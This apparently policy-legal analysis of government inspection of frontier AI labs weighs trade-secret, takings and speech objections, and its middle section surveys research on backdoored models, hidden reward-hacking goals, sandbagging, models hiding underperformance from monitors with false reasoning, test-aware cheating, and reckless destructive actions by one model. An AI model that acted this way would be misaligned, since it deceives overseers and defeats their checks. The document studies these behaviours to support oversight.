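In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, defended the idea on 1 December at an EU ministers' meeting in Brussels. He noted that Dario Amodei had just proposed involving independent experts in development and testing, but argued that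 companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

The proposal would address a gap in the AI Act, which may not cover a model before its release. But most of the leading Western developers do their research in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, which would put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on a company that kept its best model for internal use and sold nothing in Europe.

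The power to stop development also goes well beyond inspection, and it might make a team less willing to show inspectors early results. Hungary could reduce this problem by having the experts report to a separate body that would decide whether to intervene. The company would then argue with that body instead of the inspectors.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, already let the authorities inspect providers without requiring suspicion. A provider must cooperate and explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling that data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give officials the technical and data support they need. The measures don't mention weights, though an official could argue that "technical support" includes access to them. Officials involved in an inspection must keep trade secrets and personal information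 confidential.

The measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public in China, so a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's research model would fall outside them. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which means officials can use the same inspection power to enforce political censorship. A country that borrowed the power would need to limit what officials could use it for.

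### Capture, cost, expertise and discretion

An inspector who spends years in one company's offices may start to think like its engineers or hope to work there, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, normally to seven years. A shorter limit would make sense for AI, where staff and methods change quickly, but the agency would lose inspectors who had learned how the company worked. A ban on joining the company soon after inspecting it would also help, though it might put off good applicants who could earn far more in industry.

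Inspectors can also fail without being captured. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years, even though the plant had resident inspectors. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Supporters can fairly reply that failures get more attention than the accidents inspectors prevent. But an AI law would need to give inspectors a way to get a prompt response to their warnings, as well as on-site access.

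The cost should be manageable. Placing four inspectors at each of ten developers would take 40 people, slightly more than the European Commission's evaluation unit had in July. Technical support would add to this, but governments could charge developers for it, as US regulators already charge banks and nuclear plants. For the companies, the larger burden would be the time senior engineers spent answering questions.

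The burden of standing access also depends on which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may adjust their training to stay below a computing threshold, and that regulators may end up auditing training practices without making anyone safer. They suggest basing coverage on a company's total spending on AI research or computing power instead. That would suit standing access, because an inspector assigned to a company could follow every model it was working on without first proving that each one had crossed a threshold.

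Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. The US government's main AI testing body had no head in November, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026). An inspector who doesn't understand the alerts could do harm by reassuring everyone that an official had looked at them. Supporters answer that officials can't become experts on systems they never see, and that regular access would teach them more than occasional reports. That is a good reason to start with small teams and borrow outside specialists, but not to give inexperienced officials the power to stop a training run.

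Two justices raised the objection about discretion in *Dewey*. Stewart warned that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and remove its protection against warrantless searches, one industry after another. Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result but also doubted the reasoning. He wrote that Congress had regulated illegal drugs for longer than mines, yet the Court would surely strike down a law allowing warrantless searches of property where officials reasonably expected to find drugs.

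Supporters can answer much of this by copying the mining law's limits, including fixed visits and published standards. They should also copy its ban on forcible entry. A developer could then let an inspector read its alerts and test results but refuse a demand to fine-tune an unreleased model. The agency would have to persuade a judge that the law allowed the test.

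## What model internals reveal that outputs do not

A judge deciding whether inspectors may fine-tune an unreleased model would probably ask what they could learn from fine-tuning it that they couldn't learn from querying it. The five positions first disagree on this question. If regulators can learn enough from queries, the case for opening weights and activations is weak, and voluntary testing may cover most of what a government needs. If queries miss important things, someone has to examine the internals, and the next question is who that should be.

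### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues started the current debate in 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send queries and read the answers. Some companies preferred to limit auditors' access in this way. In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU AI Act, Google argued that auditors would always have better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

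Their main objection to black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testing can find failures but can't rule them out. For example, tests will miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, unless they include that phrase. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw.

An inspector with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. The inspector can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and so find inputs that make the model fail. Altering the activations directly sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger with text. The inspector can also study the parts of a system separately to learn whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it, which may be impossible to tell from outputs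 alone. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief won't be running the filter.

The article surveys techniques, so it shows what inspectors could do with internals but not how often internals would change their conclusions. One of its examples suggests that inspectors may not always need a model's own weights. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 didn't use those models' weights. Researchers developed them on open models and found that they also worked on the closed ones.

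### Three audits with different resources

Goyal and colleagues measured how much internals help with three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as auditors and varied how much of the model each probe had access to, how much data it was given and its size, which stood in for computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence in that answer, then the activations in the hidden layers that process the input in sequence, working back from the output towards the input.

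In one audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different amounts of bias. They then used probes to estimate each classifier's unfairness, defined as the gap between its average predictions for two groups, from 4 to 100 queries. Access to internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For reasonably large probes, using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. A regulator investigating discrimination should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

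Another audit tried to catch a developer that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that changed the answer but kept the model's confidence about the same. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

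Probes given only the answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had, so any detection depended on internals. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average of about 0.69 is far from proof, although it includes probes with very little data. When the researchers stopped matching the model's confidence, a probe given that confidence detected the substitution almost perfectly.

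The experiment also assumes that the cheating developer hands over real activations from the substituted input. A determined developer might fabricate those too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking activations across many layers is harder than changing one answer. Officials could avoid much of the problem by running the queries themselves on the developer's machines.

The remaining audit tested lie detection on four open language models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

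Nearly all the benefit of internals came from the first hidden layer that the researchers opened, the one nearest the output. It raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for the missing access. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

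The benefit also varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral's but only 0.08 for Google's. A legislature that based its required depth of access on tests of one model could easily require too much or too little access to the next.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying itself. A regulator will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide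 to how well probes would work in a real investigation.

Even that result may overstate what an inspector could detect, because the researchers knew which replies were lies and could train their probes on them. An inspector investigating a real model usually doesn't know this. The study also examined only activations, so it doesn't show how much an auditor would gain from fine-tuning a model or reading its training data and logs.

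### Searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded (reward hacking) and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the goal, while the team limited to an API did not.

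This experiment, often cited in favour of white-box access, involved one model and a handful of teams. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. If the data revealed the goal, a regulator might need the developer's records more than the model.

A larger experiment was less favourable to internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open Meta model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

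The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which didn't use internals. That tool used a second AI model to write a wide variety of raw texts, which the model then continued without the usual chat format. Another successful tool wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

Tools that used activations helped only with the easier models. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models that researchers had trained most thoroughly not to reveal their hidden behavior, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. The agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, an internal tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking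 general questions about puzzles.

The agent in this study ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the lead over white-box tools may shrink as investigating agents improve. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors need, but they published the models and code so others can check the result.

The most effective "black-box" methods in this study involved writing the start of the model's reply or leaving out the chat format. A developer can prevent customers from doing either, so an inspector with an ordinary customer account might not be able to use these methods. A legal right to query a model should include both options, which don't require access to the weights.

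### Models that hide what they can do

A regulator may care less about a model's goals than about its abilities, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Tests can understate these abilities if the model "sandbags", meaning that it does worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with other researchers. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

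The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

Probes did better than transcripts at first, and correctly flagged deception in one model. But the red team had also given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms that the blue team couldn't distinguish from real ones.

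The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved an honest model.

The result is more useful to regulators than one would expect from the score. An official can find out how dangerous a model is by fine-tuning it and measuring how well it performs, without proving that it was sandbagging. But fining a developer for rigging a test requires showing that the earlier result was false and that someone was responsible, and a jump in performance after fine-tuning doesn't establish either.

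Fine-tuning may work less well on some models. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those that a model hides through its own reasoning. Their red team also trained its models to deceive, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to deception that arises by accident. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes another method that needs the weights. Researchers add random noise to them, which can disrupt the sandbagging while leaving much of the model's ability in place.

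### Models that notice they are being tested

Inspectors have a related problem if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open models recognise tests. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator. In at least one layer of every model, the probe separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

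The models rarely mentioned tests in their text. Another AI model read thousands of their replies and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the reply would mention a test. An inspector who read only the text would therefore have missed most of whatever the probe was detecting. But benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat, so the probe may partly have detected this difference in style rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

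There is also some evidence from frontier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internals and found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the test transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

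Queries can help answer that. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's rate. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, but it took a couple of days and required no access to internals.

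Anthropic's tools estimate how often test awareness affects a model when nobody has mentioned a test, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt measures how much an obvious hint changes the model's behaviour. An agency with only the second kind of evidence could easily miss a model that recognises tests from subtler clues.

Inspectors with access to a model's activations may also be able to adjust them to get a better idea of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model that researchers had trained to add optional notes called type hints to its Python code during tests, but not in ordinary use. When they pushed its activations towards the pattern for ordinary use, the model added fewer type hints.

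### Internals as evidence

Developers will challenge readings of activations if regulators use them to justify a fine or a recall. One good reason to do so is that even a very good detector produces many false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and a detector catches 95 percent of lies but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 95 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so about 98 percent of its flags would be wrong.

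Inspection tools can also produce false evidence. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one tool altered the models' activations to make the models more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Courts should be at least as wary of a confession from a model whose activations an inspector has changed as they would be of one from an exhausted suspect.

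A regulator also cannot validate a detector once and use it everywhere. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites recent work in which probes performed differently from model to model and did poorly on new kinds of deception. Goyal and colleagues found much the same. Before relying on a probe, an agency should have to show that it works on the model in question, including when honest behaviour looks odd.

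A warning from a probe can still give an investigator good reason to read certain logs or run another test, even if it would be a poor basis for a penalty. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. An official who read that report would want to see the transcripts and ask what the company did next.

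### Questions that logs and staff can answer

Model weights don't contain much of what a regulator needs to know, such as who approved a test, whether anyone read an alert or why a company released a model despite a bad result. METR's investigators, for example, reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did from transcripts and reasoning text, without querying the main model.

Investigators also need logs before they run any experiment on the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a developer can update a model without telling anyone, so an investigator who queries it a month after an incident may be testing a different version. Without records of the version, prompts and settings, even an investigator with full access to the weights may be unable to reproduce what happened.

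Reasoning text is more useful for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites an experiment in which frontier models hid deliberate underperformance from a monitor 16 to 36 percent of the time by writing false reasoning. An inspector can treat an incriminating passage as a lead, but shouldn't clear a model just because its reasoning looks innocent.

Documents can show auditors where to look as well as who was responsible. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that trained a model on judgements from an unrepresentative group of people. An auditor who knew this would know which biases to test for. They also cite audits of widely used training datasets that found previously overlooked hateful material and images of child abuse. Querying a model would not have been a sensible way to find those images.

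### How far the results apply to frontier models

The experiments that compared different levels of access all used models much weaker than today's best. Two of the audits by Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The contests run by Taylor and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues relied mainly on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Researchers had also planted the behaviours, and a behaviour added through narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over months of ordinary training.

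Whatever a model's size, unfairness in its outputs will show in those outputs, and an answer alone can't prove which input produced it. The exact scores don't generalize as well, because the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 comes from averaging four models that already differed widely from one another. That difference isn't a sound basis for an access rule covering GPT-6.2 Astra.

Black-box tests are probably less reliable on frontier models, because test awareness seems to grow with a model's size, according to work cited by Heidari and colleagues. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. This strengthens the argument for examining internals. But the tools for reading internals are harder to check on a frontier model, since nobody knows what it is hiding, and most published results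 come from the company that built the model.

### Matching access to the question

Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results. This is a reasonable guide for routine testing, but it works less well for investigations, because a minor update can cause a serious incident, and a regulator asking what the company knew may not need the model at all. The experiments support basing access on the question the regulator needs to answer rather than on the kind of release.

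| What the regulator wants to know | Access to ask for first | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups of people differently? | Plenty of queries | Training data, if the cause matters |
| What is the most dangerous thing it can do? | Queries to a version without safeguards | Fine-tuning, if it may be hiding abilities |
| Does it behave differently during tests? | The same task with and without signs of a test | Activations, if it may notice subtler clues |
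| Is the developer falsifying the model's answers? | Queries that officials run on the developer's machines | Activations, if they can't control the machines |
| What caused an incident? | Logs, transcripts and reasoning text | Fine-tuning data and weights, if training may be the cause |
| What did the company know before release? | Internal test reports, messages and interviews | Queries, to check whether its reports were accurate |

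The strongest case for white-box access is testing for dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning recovered abilities that transcripts, prompts and probes had missed. The case for reading activations is weaker and rests mostly on detecting falsified answers and test awareness. Inspectors can fine-tune a model and read its activations without taking a copy of the weights.

Inspectors need enough time to use deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, one of them the UK institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The blue team in the sandbagging contest had the equivalent of a week's work by four people before it could train the models, and it got four out of five wrong. A law that grants deep access but lets the developer set a three-day limit would give inspectors little they could use.

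## Trade secret, property and speech objections

Even if a search is lawful, a developer can still object to what the government does with the results. It could argue that officials are taking its property without paying, forcing it to speak, or breaking a trade agreement. None of these objections would defeat a well-drafted law that let inspectors examine a model and required them to keep its secrets. The property objection would be much stronger if officials published the weights or shared them with a competitor.

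### Property and the promise of confidentiality

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Weights could count as private property because American companies mostly protect them as trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come from a mathematical training process. Trade secret protection lasts only while the information is secret, so it doesn't cover weights that a company has published.

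The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued because the law let the EPA use this data when considering competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Whether the EPA would be taking Monsanto's secrets depended on what protection the law guaranteed when the company submitted them.

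| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Some years of exclusive use or compensation, but the EPA could disclose most safety data | No, if the EPA kept to those terms |

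Courts in takings cases usually weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations. In *Monsanto*, those expectations decided the case. Between 1972 and 1978, Congress had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto was entitled to rely on that. After 1978, the company knew the EPA might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in return for the right to sell pesticides.

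Monsanto also cited a general statute that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. The Court did not treat this as a promise of secrecy, because Congress could later authorise disclosure. An AI developer would therefore want a guarantee of confidentiality in the inspection law itself.

Even a company that won its claim would normally receive money, and the law would stay in place. The Court ruled that the trial judge should not have blocked the pesticide law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

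In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts disclosure law before they had handed anything over. The law required them to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, and it allowed the state to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies won two to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed all three factors and thought a merely possible health benefit could not justify destroying such valuable secrets. Judge Selya thought it was enough that the companies reasonably expected their recipes to stay secret.

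Texas required a similar list for each brand but barred officials from publishing trade secrets. The tobacco companies complied with the Texas law and never challenged it.

According to Musser, *Philip Morris* is the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. Torruella noted that courts don't normally block a law on this ground if the owner can claim compensation, but Massachusetts lost partly because it failed to raise that point.

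### What officials do with the weights

If an inspector examines weights on the developer's machines under a duty of confidentiality, the developer keeps its secret and its lead over competitors. This is close to the arrangement the tobacco companies accepted in Texas, and it is unlikely to be a taking.

A developer might argue instead that resident inspectors take its property by occupying its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, and that the government could make reasonable inspections a condition of a permit.

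Copying the weights is riskier for the government, and much depends on how it uses the copy. If officials only test it, the weights stay secret and the developer has probably lost little that a court would compensate. If an intelligence agency used the copy for its own projects, that would look much more like a taking, because the agency would otherwise have to buy the product.

Thieves might also steal the agency's copy. The developer could then lose the full value of its trade secret and still receive no compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because courts don't usually treat an unintended loss as a taking. A law that allowed copying should specify who pays for such a loss.

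Giving the weights to a competitor would repeat what Monsanto complained about, and publishing them would destroy the secret completely. Compensation for a leading model could run to billions of dollars. Publishing an inspector's conclusions is much safer, because a finding that a model can break into a company's network doesn't reveal how to build the model.

Musser suggests that legislators could refuse to promise secrecy, which would leave the government free to publish information later. This approach follows from *Monsanto*, but a developer could cite *Philip Morris* and sue before submitting anything. For weights, a firm promise of secrecy is better, because a regulator will rarely have a good reason to publish them. The law could separately reserve the right to publish test results and incident reports. It could also send disputes over compensation to arbitration first, as the pesticide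 law did.

The government might argue that developers accept disclosure in return for permission to sell their models. Torruella rejected a similar argument in *Philip Morris*, reasoning that permission to sell a legal product is not a special benefit like a pesticide registration. The Supreme Court took the same view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where officials had demanded part of farmers' raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A model that can break into company networks is closer to the pesticide, but officials would still need to show that the information they wanted related to that danger.

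EU law is more favourable to regulators here. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place rules that require companies to reveal secrets to public authorities, and the AI Act requires officials to protect what they receive.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has raised these arguments against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The company sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, three days before the first deadline. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics, such as who owns the data, how much there is and whether it includes personal information. The law does not let officials inspect anything.

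In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague to follow. It argued that the summaries would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods, and that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but found xAI's claim too abstract and criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A company can't easily prove that a summary would reveal a secret without describing the secret, though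 courts can hear such evidence in private. A developer resisting an inspection would likewise need to specify which records contain secrets and how the inspection would expose them.

xAI came closer on speech. Long extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. He left room for evidence that the summaries are of little use to consumers. He also thought it too early to find the law unconstitutionally vague.

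xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The rest of the case is on hold and the law remains in force. Both xAI and OpenAI have posted summaries that describe their data in broad categories, so compliance has not yet required much detail.

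One obstacle for xAI is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report pricing information to the state. But the court has also taken compelled-speech claims seriously. In November 2025 it blocked one of California's two climate disclosure laws while an appeal was pending and left the other in force, according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*.

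A victory for xAI would not necessarily prevent inspections, because xAI mainly objects that competitors would read the summaries. Inspectors could see far more detail without revealing any of it to competitors.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly courts review a disclosure law depends largely on what a company must disclose and to whom.

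California calls the AB 2013 summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

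This reasoning fits a confidential inspection less well, because a report that only officials can read doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot. A developer could therefore ask for stricter review of a rule that required it to write such reports. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law on social media. Those parts required companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, which the court saw as forcing them to speak about controversial subjects.

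Most of an inspector's work requires no statement from the company. An official who reads existing logs or runs a test on the developer's machines does not make the company express an opinion. The compelled-speech objection is more plausible when a law requires new written explanations, and legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts and test results. Asking how often a model helped testers write malware is much safer than asking whether its political answers are fair.

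### Whether weights are speech

A developer might also claim that the weights are protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely mainly on a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel accepted that source code could be protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher contrast source code with object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Weights seem closer to object code, since hardly anyone could learn an idea by reading them.

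The case is weak authority for either side. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. A developer could also argue that training a model to answer in a particular way is an editorial choice, somewhat like a newspaper's decision about what to print.

Even if a court accepted that, it could still allow inspections. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs, although nobody suspected the paper of a crime. Congress later gave journalists more protection by statute. Mark and Scher mainly address laws that stop a company from releasing a model, which would restrict speech far more than an inspection does.

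The First Amendment could block an inspection that officials ordered as punishment. If a regulator chose to inspect Grok because it disliked the political slant of the chatbot's answers, xAI would have a good claim whether or not weights are speech. Choosing inspection targets under a neutral plan, as *Camara* allows, would make such abuse harder.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding foreign companies' source code. For example, Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars the three countries from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

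The USMCA's ban protects only software that belongs to someone from another member country. It could help OpenAI against Canada, or the Canadian developer Cohere against the United States, but not OpenAI against its own government. The EU is not a member, so American developers can't use the agreement to resist the AI Act.

Under an exception to the ban, a regulator or court may require a company to provide its code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This threshold is fairly low because the regulator doesn't need a judge's approval, and the separate mention of inspections suggests that it doesn't need to suspect the company of wrongdoing.

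The word "specific" still excludes some demands. Canada could probably examine OpenAI's code during a scheduled annual inspection, but it would struggle to defend a rule requiring every foreign developer to deposit its code with an agency before selling a model. Resident inspectors are an intermediate case, and would be easier to defend if they requested particular code for a stated purpose.

The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has almost the same exception. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the UK, has no express exception for investigations, but its ban covers only mass-market software. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress more room to regulate technology companies.

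The USMCA's ban on requiring access to source code probably doesn't cover weights. Programmers write source code, whereas training produces weights, and the agreement mentions algorithms only when source code expresses them. A developer could reply that the ban exists to protect valuable secrets in software, and that a model's most valuable secrets are in its weights. But even if the ban did cover weights, its exception would let a government demand them for a specific inspection. The dispute would therefore matter mainly for a rule that required every developer to hand over its weights.

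A developer would also need its own government's help to enforce the clause, because the USMCA leaves such disputes to the member countries. The country demanding access could then invoke the agreement's exception for essential security interests, and probably would if the model could help someone attack its power grid.

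## Inspecting weights without taking a copy

A duty of confidentiality protects a developer only if officials can prevent theft of its weights and don't use them for their own purposes. Developers have reason to doubt both. Both risks are smaller if inspectors can examine the weights without taking a copy, as weapons inspectors and experts in lawsuits already do with other secrets.

### Theft

RAND published the standard study of weight theft in 2024. It identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Level 5 should stop even a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May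 2026) is a first attempt at a standard for reaching level 5.

The leading developers are far from that level. Two people quoted in the Financial Times said OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a December summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Storing a copy of the weights in a government vault would give thieves a second place to steal them from, even if the vault were safer than the company's own servers. If thieves had an independent 5 percent chance each year of breaking into each place, the second copy would raise the yearly risk of theft from 5 percent to almost 10. An agency that kept every developer's weights would be a very attractive target, because thieves could take them all in one break-in.

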